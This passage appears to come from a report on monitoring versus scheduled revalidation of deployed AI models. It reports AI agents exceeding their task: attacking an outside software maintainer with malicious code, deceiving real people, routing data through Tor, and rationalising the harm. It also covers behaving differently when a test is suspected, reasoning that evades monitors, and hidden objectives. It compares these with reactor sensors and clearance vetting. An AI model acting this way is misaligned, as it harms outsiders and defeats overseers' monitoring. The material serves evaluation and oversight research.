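AISI named several contributing causes. The task was very difficult, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. No instruction limited use of the internet connection to downloading tools or prohibited deceiving people. But in some runs the agent had all the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended and still went beyond the task. AISI also stressed that the agents had not broken out of their test environment, and that it had no clear indication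 of similar activity outside testing.

The incident supports both sides of the argument about monitoring. Security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, when it detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and the general-purpose monitoring was not designed to follow what the agents did. The testing exposed a dangerous disposition before ordinary use did, although AISI was testing for hacking ability and had not thought of the condition that brought it out. Examiners can evidently find behaviour they were not looking for if they make the tests hard and varied enough, but they need to contain the tests better than AISI did.

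### What the investigation found

AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* in November 2026. The model had referred to real people as "personas", so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether it had mistaken them for part of the exercise.

The researchers went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers added as many as 16 clarifications to this summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it directly whether the attack would be harmful.

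With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often continued an attack that, when asked, they described as harmful. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models, all from Anthropic. Either way, examiners cannot learn much about a model's disposition by asking it what it would do. AISI had met the same problem with cheating in its cyber tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models called their own behaviour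 wrong in fewer than half the cases.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded it because it helped models complete tasks, though they say their evidence for this is indirect.

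If Järviniemi and colleagues are right, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning will be less sensitive than it looks. They cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged a similar incident of its own, because the model's reasoning presented the actions as legitimate.

The investigation is limited because it relies heavily on what the models wrote about themselves, covers only cybersecurity exercises and took place in simulations that some models recognised. AISI was also examining its own incident, although it shared the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review.

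### A hundred simulated scenarios

A single incident cannot show how common a disposition is. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., September 2026) reports results from 100 simulated scenarios with similar features. In each, an agent faced a difficult hacking exercise, earlier attempts had failed and the internet appeared to be open. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Some runs ended before the agent could reach that stage, so the rates might have been higher with more time.

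OpenAI's cyber filters, which would probably have blocked much of this behaviour, were off in these tests, so the rates apply to the model rather than the product customers use.

The November report extended the comparison to eight models. The last column below applies the formula 1 − (1 − r)^k with ten runs.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Chance of seeing it in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
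| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32 per cent | 98 per cent |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8 per cent | 57 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | None | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | None | Unknown |

For most of these models, an examiner who tested the right condition ten times would still have a good chance of missing the behaviour. Opus 5.5 showed no instance in 300 runs, which puts an upper limit of about 1 per cent on its rate, or closer to 3 per cent if all three runs of a scenario tend to go the same way.

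The exact wording of a condition also affects how often the behaviour appears. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early testing, it attempted delivery in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. An examiner who wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once needs 5 runs with the first wording and 36 with the second.

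In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as approval. Such replies are common in software that runs agents without supervision. If the headquarters connected its model to the supply system and let it work overnight, the model might well receive one.

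### When the model believes nobody is watching

A model may behave better when it suspects a test, or worse when it thinks its surroundings are simulated, and both possibilities make AISI's results harder to interpret. Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool responses were fabricated, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 per cent, so these two models might behave better in a real setting. The newer Anthropic models might behave worse in a real setting. They attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that AISI was testing their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognising the test.

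Misbehaviour that appears only when a model takes a request to be real is more likely to occur under monitoring than in traditional tests. In the OpenAI study of replayed traffic, a detector classified almost every traditional test as a test, but only about 5 per cent of real conversations. Suppose that a model classifies requests in the same way and misbehaves in one of every 1,000 that it takes to be real, but never in the others. A thousand traditional tests, of which it takes 1 per cent to be real, would have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the behaviour. One day of traffic at the headquarters would have an 85 per cent chance of containing an instance.

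The staff would still have to recognise that instance as a failure, which is hard if the model's reasoning makes it look legitimate. Even so, an operator who has only traditional tests would be unwise to switch off the monitor.

### Are the conditions contrived?

A fair objection is that all this evidence comes from conditions that researchers set up. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour that they later failed to remove. AISI removed the filters, allowed internet access and set tasks that were close to impossible. It also told the model that wrote its 100 scenarios which situations were likely to bring out the behaviour. A system that misbehaves under such conditions may still be safe in ordinary use.

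The objection is weaker against the July incident than against the simulations, because Mythos 5 tried to deceive real people and nobody had asked it to. The simulated results don't depend on a few extreme scenarios, since Astra's rate in the September test is still more than a quarter without the ten most provocative ones. Astra also took unsanctioned actions in a separate set of scenarios that did not begin with a summary of failed attempts, although the researchers had chosen those scenarios for their effect on GPT-5.6 Sol.

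But the objection is right that such tests estimate only r, the probability of the behaviour once the condition holds, and leave q unknown. If a model attacked outsiders in 29 per cent of runs, an operator still does not know how often its own system will face a similar situation. A model that only summarises reports and has no tools will never face one that allows this particular behaviour.

To estimate q, the staff can search the log for the condition instead of the behaviour. They could count the tasks on which the model failed several times in a row, or the times its questions received an automatic reply. If they find forty such cases a day, a test that creates one is hardly contrived. The belief that the world is simulated also occurs in real work, in 0.76 per cent of OpenAI's internal traffic according to a company figure cited by Järviniemi and colleagues. At that rate, it would occur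 in about 15 of the headquarters model's requests a day, although that model's work differs considerably from that of OpenAI's agents.

If the log contains no instance, the staff know only that q was probably below 1 in 243,000 over the past year. They then have to ask, as with unused abilities, who or what could produce the condition. An outsider can send a phrase, and a date will arrive on its own, but open internet access requires a configuration change, and the staff can check whether anyone can make that change without approval. For a trigger planted in training, the staff need to know where the training data came from and who fine-tuned the model, which the supplier may not disclose.

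Examiners can also remove a test's artificial features one at a time and see whether the behaviour persists. AISI did this when it clarified the scope of the task, and Astra's rate fell from 52 to 8 per cent. At the headquarters, examiners could start with the most provocative version of a task, then restore the filters, the real instructions and the normal time limit in turn. If the behaviour disappears when they restore the filters, the operator knows that the system's safety depends on them and that it would need to test the system again before changing or removing them.

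## Security clearances and reactor sensors, where continuous checks replaced scheduled ones

Two fields outside AI have already made a change like the one the headquarters is considering. The US government has stopped reinvestigating most security clearance holders at fixed intervals, and some nuclear power plants no longer calibrate every safety sensor each time they refuel. Continuous checks replaced much of this scheduled work. An operator may reasonably ask why a program that summarises reports needs more than continuous checks if they are good enough for people who handle secrets and for instruments that can shut down a reactor.

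### Continuous vetting of people

Under periodic reinvestigation, investigators rechecked a clearance holder's trustworthiness after a fixed number of years. If police arrested a holder a month after a reinvestigation, the agency might not learn of it for years unless somebody reported it. The vetting system was also slow. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025), a report by the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, puts the backlog at about 725,000 cases in April 2018. The government began a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0 in 2018.

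Continuous vetting, which replaced reinvestigation as part of the reform, consists mainly of automated checks of public records, government data and the agency's own data. Agencies also enrol staff in Rap Back, a criminal database run by the FBI. Investigators follow up alerts from these checks, for instance about criminal activity. The system has never relied on automated checks alone, because it also includes some investigative work at set times or after particular events.

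Agencies told GAO that the main benefit of continuous checks was real-time information about their staff, which an investigation every few years cannot provide. Cost also mattered. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which is in charge of the reform, counts the end of reinvestigations as progress in eliminating waste.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out background investigations, retired periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with "only a few limited exceptions". By then agencies had mostly stopped scheduling them, with the number falling from 7,716 in the first quarter of 2025 to 73 in the second quarter of 2026. DCSA is still completing those that agencies ordered earlier.

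One scheduled check remains, an update of the personnel form every five years. In April 2026 DCSA began using a new questionnaire for these updates. A form is a much weaker check than an investigation, because people can leave out what they want to hide, but it can cover matters that do not appear in any database.

### Evidence on whether the vetting works

GAO asked 45 agencies and a sample of 626 contractors how the reform had affected their ability to manage risk when taking on new staff. The 45 agencies employ about 80 per cent of federal personnel.

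| Effect on managing risk | Agencies | Contractors (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | 51 per cent | 22 per cent |
| No change | 27 per cent | 45 per cent |
| Somewhat reduced | 9 per cent | 8 per cent |
| No basis to judge | 13 per cent | 25 per cent |

The results are mildly favourable, but they are weak evidence about ending reinvestigations. The question was about new staff, while reinvestigations were for people who already held a clearance. The answers are also opinions, and the contractor estimates have a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points.

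The Performance Accountability Council rates its progress on risk management as "Poor", the second-lowest of five grades, and blames delays in improving continuous vetting. By mid-2026, agencies had enrolled 78 per cent of the people continuous vetting should eventually cover. For non-sensitive "public trust" posts, the share was only 54 per cent, up from 27 per cent nine months earlier. The council had reported by January 2025 that all national security personnel were enrolled, so the gaps are mainly among other staff. However, DCSA's director confirmed to GAO that some enrolled people were not yet being checked continuously.

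Enrolment figures measure how many people the checks cover. They don't measure sensitivity, the share of untrustworthy people the checks identify. A spy who commits no other offence might pass every automated check for years. In 2023, GAO listed measuring the quality of the clearance process as an unsolved problem. The reform is therefore a precedent for replacing scheduled checks with continuous ones, but only weak evidence that doing so works.

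Continuous vetting also did not eliminate investigations. DCSA's pending cases rose from 101,000 to 121,000 in the second quarter of 2026, partly because investigators had to follow up its alerts. An AI operator that disbanded its examiners and let its test material go out of date would lack the people and tests it needs to investigate alerts from its own monitoring.

### How sensors check one another

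The evidence from nuclear power is better, because engineers ran the old and new methods side by side. It concerns pressure transmitters, which turn pressure into an electrical signal. Plants also use them to measure water levels and flows. Transmitters can drift, meaning their readings gradually move away from the true value.

In a traditional calibration, technicians feed a transmitter known inputs across its whole range and adjust the transmitter if its outputs fall outside the tolerance. Plants have usually done this once per fuel cycle (every 18 to 24 months). Much of this work is unnecessary. The 2021 *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* cites data showing that about 90 per cent of transmitters hold their calibration for longer than a typical fuel cycle.

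Calibration can also do harm. EPRI's *Plant Application of On-Line Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension of Safety-Related Instruments* (2006), a report by the American power companies' research institute, describes how technicians' mistakes during an outage at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, introduced errors in about 5 per cent of its transmitters. Calibration also exposes staff to radiation and can prolong the outage.

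Online monitoring makes use of the fact that a plant often has several transmitters measuring the same thing. Suppose that the true pressure is T. Each reading xᵢ contains an error c that all the transmitters share and an error dᵢ of its own:

xᵢ = T + c + dᵢ

Subtracting the average of the readings, x̄, leaves

xᵢ − x̄ = dᵢ − d̄

where d̄ is the average of the individual errors. T cancels out, so the staff can find a faulty transmitter without knowing the true pressure. But c cancels out as well. If one of four transmitters drifts upwards by 1 bar, it reads 0.75 bar above the average while the others read 0.25 bar below it. If all four drift upwards by 1 bar, every deviation is zero and the monitor shows nothing wrong.

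Rick Rusaw, an EPRI manager, told Nuclear Engineering International that the method needs at least three sensors and ideally four. Even then the average is uncertain, so engineers tighten the alarm limits to compensate. In one of EPRI's examples, the other uncertainties would permit a deviation of 0.94 bar, but the average is uncertain by 0.5 bar, so the limit is 0.44 bar. A less accurate average leads to tighter limits and so to more false alarms.

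### The part of the range that nobody sees

Most pressures and levels stay nearly constant when a reactor runs at steady power, so the comparison tests each transmitter at roughly one point in its range. The most important point is the trip setpoint, the value at which the safety system acts. The NRC notes that readings commonly never reach it during normal operation, start-up or shutdown.

The kind of drift determines what the staff can infer about the setpoint. A zero shift adds the same error at every reading, so checking the transmitter at a single point is enough to reveal it. In the usual kind of span shift, the error grows with the reading. A transmitter that reads 2 per cent too high is wrong by 0.4 bar at 20 bar and by 3.6 bar at 180 bar.

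Some sensors have nothing to measure in ordinary operation. The auxiliary feedwater system is normally idle, so its flow sensor reads about zero. It would read the same if it failed and its output dropped to zero. The headquarters has the same problem with crisis reports in a quiet year.

### What the regulator accepted in 2000

The regulator's first evaluation of online monitoring dates from July 2000, and EPRI's *On-Line Monitoring Technical Specification Instruments* (2002) reprints it. The regulator found four "inherent deficiencies":

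1. Monitoring cannot check a sensor's full range, including the setpoint.
2. It compares the sensor with a calculated estimate, which is less accurate than a known input.
3. Its accuracy is not traceable to a national standard.
4. Technicians inspect the sensor less often and have fewer chances to notice something odd.

Monitoring could replace scheduled calibration only if it did every part of the job at least as well, or if its weaknesses had an insignificant effect on safety and its advantages outweighed them. EPRI argued that monitoring gave greater assurance overall because staff would notice a drifting sensor during the fuel cycle instead of at the end. It did not claim that monitoring was better in every way.

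Data from a study of about 6,700 calibrations at 18 plants supported this. Transmitters were as likely to drift up as down, and those measuring the same quantity did not tend to drift together. The data also showed how an error at one point in the range related to errors at other points, so engineers could calculate an allowance for the part of the range they did not observe.

The regulator accepted the idea in principle and set 14 requirements for plants that wanted to use it. One excluded sensors that always operate near the bottom or top of their range, unless the plant could show that monitoring would work for them. Another required staff to feed the monitoring software simulated signals of known accuracy before each scheduled use and confirm that it worked. This is similar to planting known failures in the headquarters' log to measure how many the monitor catches.

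The accepted proposal also kept some calibration on a schedule. Technicians would still calibrate at least one sensor in each group at every refuelling, and every sensor at least once in eight years. If a whole group drifted together, technicians should therefore find the drift at the next refuelling, when they compare one of the group's sensors with a known input. If the monitor missed a drift in a single sensor, it could last up to eight years. The rest of the measuring chain, including the switches that trigger the safety system, kept its existing tests.

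Rusaw said that online monitoring "can't be used as a direct substitute for calibration", although the regulator accepted it for verifying the last calibration. American plants made little use of this permission at first. Brent Shumaker of AMS, which supplies the technology, wrote in a Department of Energy project abstract that the industry found some of the requirements too restrictive and expensive.

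### The comparison at Sizewell B

Sizewell B was well suited to the method because it has two independent protection systems and far more sensors than most plants. Before relying on the monitor, its engineers compared it with manual calibration for 64 transmitters over three fuel cycles, from October 2000 to April 2005. EPRI reports 175 comparisons:

| | Technicians left the transmitter alone | Technicians adjusted or replaced it |
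|---|---|---|
| Monitor found it in calibration | 133 | 12 |
| Monitor found it out of calibration | 22 | 8 |

The two methods agreed in 141 cases (81 per cent). A monitor that never raised an alarm would have agreed with the technicians more often, in 155 cases (89 per cent), because most of the transmitters were fine.

Detection sensitivity is a better measure. The monitor had flagged 8 of the 20 cases (40 per cent) in which technicians adjusted or replaced a transmitter. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 19 to 64 per cent. The 22 false alarms are less worrying because they only led to unnecessary calibrations, and EPRI suggests that AMS, which analysed the data, had been very cautious.

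The technicians' decisions are also an imperfect standard, because technicians sometimes make mistakes. One of the 12 transmitters that the monitor missed was only slightly too high. In four of the 12 cases, technicians recorded an error at only one point in the range, such as 97 per cent. A monitor could easily miss such an error if the plant seldom operated near that point, though these four cases do not prove that this was the reason.

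A later comparison at Sizewell B, summarised by the NRC, was much more favourable to the monitor, though it is unclear why. The monitor agreed with the technicians' calibrations in 81.8 per cent of cases, raised a false alarm in 17.7 per cent and missed a fault in about 0.5 per cent. The summary does not give the number of faulty transmitters, so the share of faults the monitor caught is uncertain. It would be about 95 per cent if 10 per cent of transmitters needed adjustment, and about 90 per cent if 5 per cent did. Sizewell B could make this comparison because technicians kept calibrating the transmitters while the monitor was on trial. An AI operator who stops revalidation when monitoring begins cannot compare the two methods in this way.

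The plant kept one scheduled calibration per group in each cycle, along with the eight-year maximum. If the monitor flags one transmitter, technicians calibrate the whole group. They also still test how quickly the transmitters respond. The plant added a visual inspection at each refuelling because technicians would handle the transmitters less often. EPRI expected the programme to shorten outages by up to five days, worth about $1 million each.

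### Later approvals in the United States

AMS submitted a new version of the method to the NRC, the American regulator, in 2020. The NRC was concerned that all the transmitters in a group might drift together, which the monitor could not detect. AMS supplied data on hundreds of transmitters, none of which showed a shared drift. Even so, plants that adopt the method must explain how they will use "backstop" intervals, after which technicians calibrate at least one transmitter in a group regardless of the monitor's readings. Groups with a greater risk of shared drift get shorter intervals. If a plant cannot show that a transmitter will work in the part of its range that normal operation does not reach, the transmitter stays on the old schedule.

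The NRC also considered what the old calibrations could detect. Earlier analyses had identified 35 ways the transmitters can fail, and drift monitoring could reveal 31 of them. In the other four, fluid inside the transmitter thickens or becomes blocked. Calibration does not check for these failures either, so replacing it with monitoring does not make them harder to detect. The case for revalidating AI likewise depends on whether revalidation finds problems that monitoring misses.

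The NRC accepted the final version of the method within the limits set in its August 2021 evaluation. AMS says that six American reactor units have since received permission to use it, and that the technology can extend calibration intervals to 12 or more fuel cycles, or at least 18 years with 18-month cycles. That interval is a supplier's claim about what is possible, and the limit for a given group of transmitters depends on its backstop.

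### Four conditions for substitution

Four things made it defensible to calibrate reactor sensors less often. Continuous vetting has some of them in a weaker form.

| Condition | Reactor sensors | Clearance holders |
|---|---|---|
| An independent reference | Other sensors, and a national standard for those that technicians calibrate | Records that courts, police and other bodies keep |
| Faults that develop gradually | Usually, since most faults appear as drift | Sometimes, if trouble leaves records before serious harm |
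| Observation of the property that matters | Yes, in the part of the range that the plant uses | Only indirectly, because a clean record is a sign of trustworthiness and no guarantee |
| A remaining scheduled check | Calibration of at least one sensor per group | A form every five years |

The headquarters could run four copies of its model and compare their summaries. This would reveal some random mistakes, but not faults in the weights, which all four copies share. Such a fault is like the error c in the formula. If all four copies leave out the tanks in reports with an obsolete map grid, their summaries agree and the comparison doesn't reveal the omission. Models from different developers would be a more independent reference, although they may still fail on the same difficult reports.

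For routine summaries, the original reports give the staff a better check than another model would. If they compare a sample of summaries with the reports, they meet this condition for omissions in that sample. The staff cannot use the reports to tell whether the model can write attack code.

A model also has no outside record to consult. Institutions such as courts and police forces record some of what people do outside work, but the headquarters model does nothing except answer requests, so they have no file on it. The closest equivalent is what other operators and examiners learn about the same model. Shared faults are an advantage here, because a fault found in one copy is probably present in all of them, so AISI's tests of Mythos 5 are useful to anyone who uses that model. But if every operator left the testing to others, there would be no such findings to share.

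When a reactor sensor drifts gradually, engineers can schedule a calibration while it is approaching its limit but still usable. A model's weights do not wear out, so an unchanged model has no equivalent of sensor drift. This is a good argument against copying a machine's maintenance schedule. However, changes that affect a model often happen all at once, as when the developer releases an update, a technician changes a setting or a crisis brings new reports. A model with a hidden trigger that alters its behavior on a certain date would also show no gradual change beforehand.

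Some of a model's faults, such as losing track of long documents, do grow gradually, and monitoring can give warning of those. It is hard to know which faults are gradual, however. Engineers could check a list of 35 failures to see which ones the monitor would catch, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a general language model can fail.

The log shows directly how well the model summarises routine reports. For latent capabilities and dispositions that depend on rare conditions, it is more like the reading from the idle feedwater system. The regulator left such sensors on the old schedule, and an operator could likewise decide which of a model's functions still need scheduled tests. The headquarters might test summaries of supply reports less often, since 1,400 of them arrive every day, but keep testing crisis reports and attack code on schedule.

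The allowance for the unseen part of a sensor's range is harder to copy for a language model. It was based on thousands of calibrations of similar devices, while the methods for extrapolating from a model's ordinary requests are based on much less data.

The clearance system and the nuclear plants both kept a scheduled check, although the clearance system's is a weak one, a form every five years. An AI operator who drops full revalidation entirely is choosing to have no scheduled check.

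The comparison with sensors suggests how scheduled tests of a model could take less work. Technicians eventually have to calibrate all four sensors in a group because each can drift on its own. Copies of a model with the same weights cannot drift apart like this, so examiners can test one copy thoroughly on behalf of a hundred headquarters. Each headquarters would still have to test its own tools, instructions and settings.

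Calibration sometimes damaged sensors that had been working properly, which was a good reason to calibrate them less often. That reason hardly applies to a model, because examiners can work on a separate copy, with no access to live systems, instead of the deployed model.

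## What a full revalidation has to test

A full revalidation of the headquarters model has eight steps. Examiners need to know which system they are testing before they start, and how well the monitor works before they give the log any weight in the decision.

| Step | Gap in monitoring that it fills | Evidence that it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the permitted use and present conditions | The log shows what came in, but not everything the system may now do | A list of changes and of earlier results that may no longer hold |
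| Measure abilities with current elicitation methods | Staff never ask for most abilities | Results for each ability that matters, with the method and budget |
| Search for conditional behaviour | The condition may never occur in the traffic | Behaviours, with the conditions that bring them out |
| Simulate rare, grave situations | The traffic contains few or none | A failure rate once the situation exists |
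| Repeat a secret fixed test set and add new tests | Traffic changes, so error rates from two years are hard to compare | The change in performance on identical tasks |
| Test the whole system with its operators and safeguards | A safeguard that nobody triggers leaves no record | The share of failures that get past filters and staff |
| Plant known failures | A clean log looks the same whether the model or the monitor is responsible | The monitor's detection sensitivity |
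| Decide on continued use | Under monitoring alone, nobody has to renew the permission | A decision with reasons and conditions |

### The system and its abilities

Suppose the headquarters approved its model for summarising English reports, without tools and with a limit of 50,000 tokens per request. Since then, officers have started asking it for translations, and a technician has connected it to a database. The examiners begin by comparing the approval with the system as it now runs, including its version, instructions, tools, limits and users. Every difference puts some earlier results in doubt. The monitoring records help because they show which new uses have appeared and which permitted uses nobody has tried.

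The examiners then test the abilities that would matter if someone used them, such as writing attack code or querying the new database for secrets. They use the best elicitation methods available at the time, up to and including fine-tuning a copy of the model. Taylor and colleagues found it easier to remove deliberate underperformance than to detect it, so they recommend that developers train a model on correct examples of the task under test. An operator can do this without first deciding whether the model is deliberately underperforming.

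### Searching without knowing the trigger

A test for conditional behaviour normally works only if the examiners think of the condition. Three recent techniques reduce that dependence, though none removes it.

One technique makes the model write the user's messages as well as its own. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it seldom admits to. Some of these models gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. A language model acting as an automated investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with them. With a tool that made the models write users' messages, it obtained messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic. It then compared how the model treated staff of different companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of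 16 on another. Examiners at the headquarters could have their model write incoming reports, then check those reports for odd features, such as an obsolete map grid.

Another technique uses the speed of learning. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reasoned that a model which already misbehaves under some condition should learn to misbehave everywhere more easily than a model that never does. The examiners write blatant examples of the behaviour, leave out any trigger, and fine-tune a copy while allowing only a fraction p of its trainable parameters to change. A grader then scores how strongly the copy shows the behaviour. If e(p) is that score and e(1) is the score when all the parameters can change, the measure is

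R = e(p) / e(1)

If R is near 1, a small adjustment was enough, which suggests the behaviour was already there. The examiners compare R with its value for other models, or for other behaviours in the same model.

Kane and colleagues tried this on five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack brought out the misbehaviour about as often in the normal model as in the faulty one, but fine-tuning 5 per cent of the parameters distinguished the two models in all five pairs. The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model that sometimes produces false reports of having run code. At 5 per cent, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large search had not found in the model.

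The examiners still have to guess which behaviour to look for, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The method may also work poorly for the headquarters. It performed worst on "laziness", in which a model completes only part of a list, and this was the tested behaviour most similar to leaving tanks out of a summary. With 5 per cent of the parameters free to change, even the model that had the habit learned it poorly. Examiners looking for omissions would have to try several fractions of the parameters, and finding nothing would be weak evidence that the model had no such habit.

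In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to get the model to describe its own behaviour. They train many versions of one base model, each with a known habit, then train a single set of extra weights that makes every version report its habit. Examiners can attach these weights to a new version whose habits they do not know. On AuditBench, an investigator with this tool succeeded 59 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for the next-best tool in their comparison. The advantage may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58 per cent for one of the older tools.

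The additional weights work best on habits a model acquired after the base model was finished. For two habits already in the base model, the rate of correct reports fell from 22 and 26 per cent to 8 and 10 per cent. The technique is therefore most useful to a headquarters that has had a contractor fine-tune a public model. Like the limited fine-tuning, it requires more access than a customer of a rented model usually has.

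### Rare situations and repeated tests

For the simulations, the examiners write the reports that would arrive on the worst day, including forged and contradictory ones. If the model can place supply orders, they also run it through a simulated night with nobody on duty. Anthropic says its own simulated tests aim to find the most concerning actions that models might try to take, however likely the opportunity is to arise in practice. The staff have to estimate that likelihood separately.

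Building scenarios from a few interchangeable parts helps testers explain a failure as well as find it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, varied the purpose of a research task, the method, whether the work might lead to the model's replacement, and whether a user was present. The headquarters could vary the source of a report, its urgency, whether it contradicts the commander, and whether an officer reads the summary before anyone acts. With two settings for each factor, there are 16 combinations. Running each combination 20 times makes 320 runs, and each setting appears in 160 of them, which is enough to notice a factor with a large effect. But if a behaviour occurs in only 1 per cent of runs of one combination, testers would need 299 runs of that combination for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

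Examiners can use a fixed test set to answer the simpler question of whether the system has become worse. Suppose they keep 1,000 reports with agreed correct summaries. The model failed on 20 of them at the last examination and fails on 35 now. If 10 reports are common to both groups, the model now fails on 25 that it used to handle and handles 10 that it used to fail. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2 per cent of the time, so the decline is probably real. The live error rate could not show this, because last year's reports may have been easier. The examiners should also run each report through the model several times, because its answers vary.

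The test set has to stay secret, or a developer may train on it, deliberately or not. Secrecy is harder to keep if the headquarters rents its model, because running the tests sends them to the supplier. New tests of similar difficulty offer a partial check, since the old set may have leaked if the model does much better on it than on the new one. New tests are also the only way to cover a tool or a kind of attack that did not exist when the examiners wrote the first thousand reports.

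### Operators, safeguards and planted failures

A model's failure does harm only if neither the filters nor the staff catch it, so revalidation has to test the whole system. Officers work through a simulated crisis shift with summaries that sometimes lack an important fact. The examiners count how many omissions the officers notice and how many forged instructions the filters stop. They also measure how long the staff take to switch off the model and carry on by hand.

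A joint exercise with the model and the officers directly measures how often a crisis summary omits an important fact and the officer doesn't notice. Multiplying results from separate tests could underestimate this rate. If the model omits an important fact from 1 in 100 summaries and officers catch four out of five omissions, multiplying gives 1 misleading summary in 500. But officers probably miss the most omissions when a report is long and confusing, which is also when the model is most likely to leave something out.

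The monitor needs a test of its own. The staff plant m known failures among the ordinary summaries, without telling the reviewers which they are, and count the number j that the monitor flags. The estimate of its detection sensitivity is

s = j / m

If the monitor finds 60 of 100 planted failures, the 95 per cent interval for s runs from about 50 to 70 per cent. A cautious operator uses the lower end, so for a headquarters that records half its requests, a clean year supports a bound of about 1 failure in 60,000 requests. If the staff had planted only 10 failures and the monitor had found 6, the interval would run from 26 to 88 per cent and the bound would weaken to about 1 in 32,000.

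A monitor's average detection rate can be high even if it misses one kind of failure entirely, so the staff should plant several kinds. If the monitor misses all 20 planted summaries with wrong place names, its sensitivity to that kind is probably below 14 per cent, however well it detects missing casualty figures. If the staff insert the failures directly into the log, they test only whether the monitor recognises them. Inserting them where summaries leave the model, before recording, also tests for gaps in the log, but the staff then have to intercept each planted summary before an officer acts on it.

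Planted failures are probably easier to spot than natural ones, because people plant the kinds of mistake they already know. Using real past failures helps correct for this, as does using omissions written by someone who knows what the reviewers usually check. Even then, the measured sensitivity is better treated as an upper estimate.

The headquarters should write its decision criteria before the results arrive, because a disappointing result may look acceptable once everyone depends on the model. For example, it might let the model place supply orders without approval only if the model refuses all 200 forged orders in the test. Even a perfect score would leave a possible failure rate of up to 1.5 per cent, so the headquarters may want a stricter rule. The record should also distinguish between problems the examiners looked for and did not find and those they never tested for. An operator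 can reasonably keep using the model for summaries but deny it access to the supply system because nobody knows how the model would use it.

### How much examiners find

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) is the best-known trial of human examiners. The researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the training data found the objective, and the team without access did not.

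One team's failure cannot show that the missing data made the difference, because the teams also differed in skill and approach, but later work also suggests that access to the data matters. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes automated investigators playing the same game. Searching the training data and examining the model's internals were key to winning. A single investigator succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42 per cent, though Anthropic had developed the investigators on the same game, so these rates may be inflated. A headquarters whose supplier discloses nothing about training has to test the model without the training data, as the failed team did.

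Examiners may also find a model's unwanted behaviours but miss the objective that causes them. On a public replica of this model, Shenoy and colleagues' additional weights brought out 16 of the 52 related behaviours, compared with 2 without the weights, but the model never stated the objective behind the behaviours. An operator who corrected those 16 would still have a model with the other 36 and the same objective.

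In AuditBench, a broader study, the investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary chat alone. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It was 22.2 per cent for the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and then had stronger training against confessing. In that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 made the results worse, partly because agents followed false leads.

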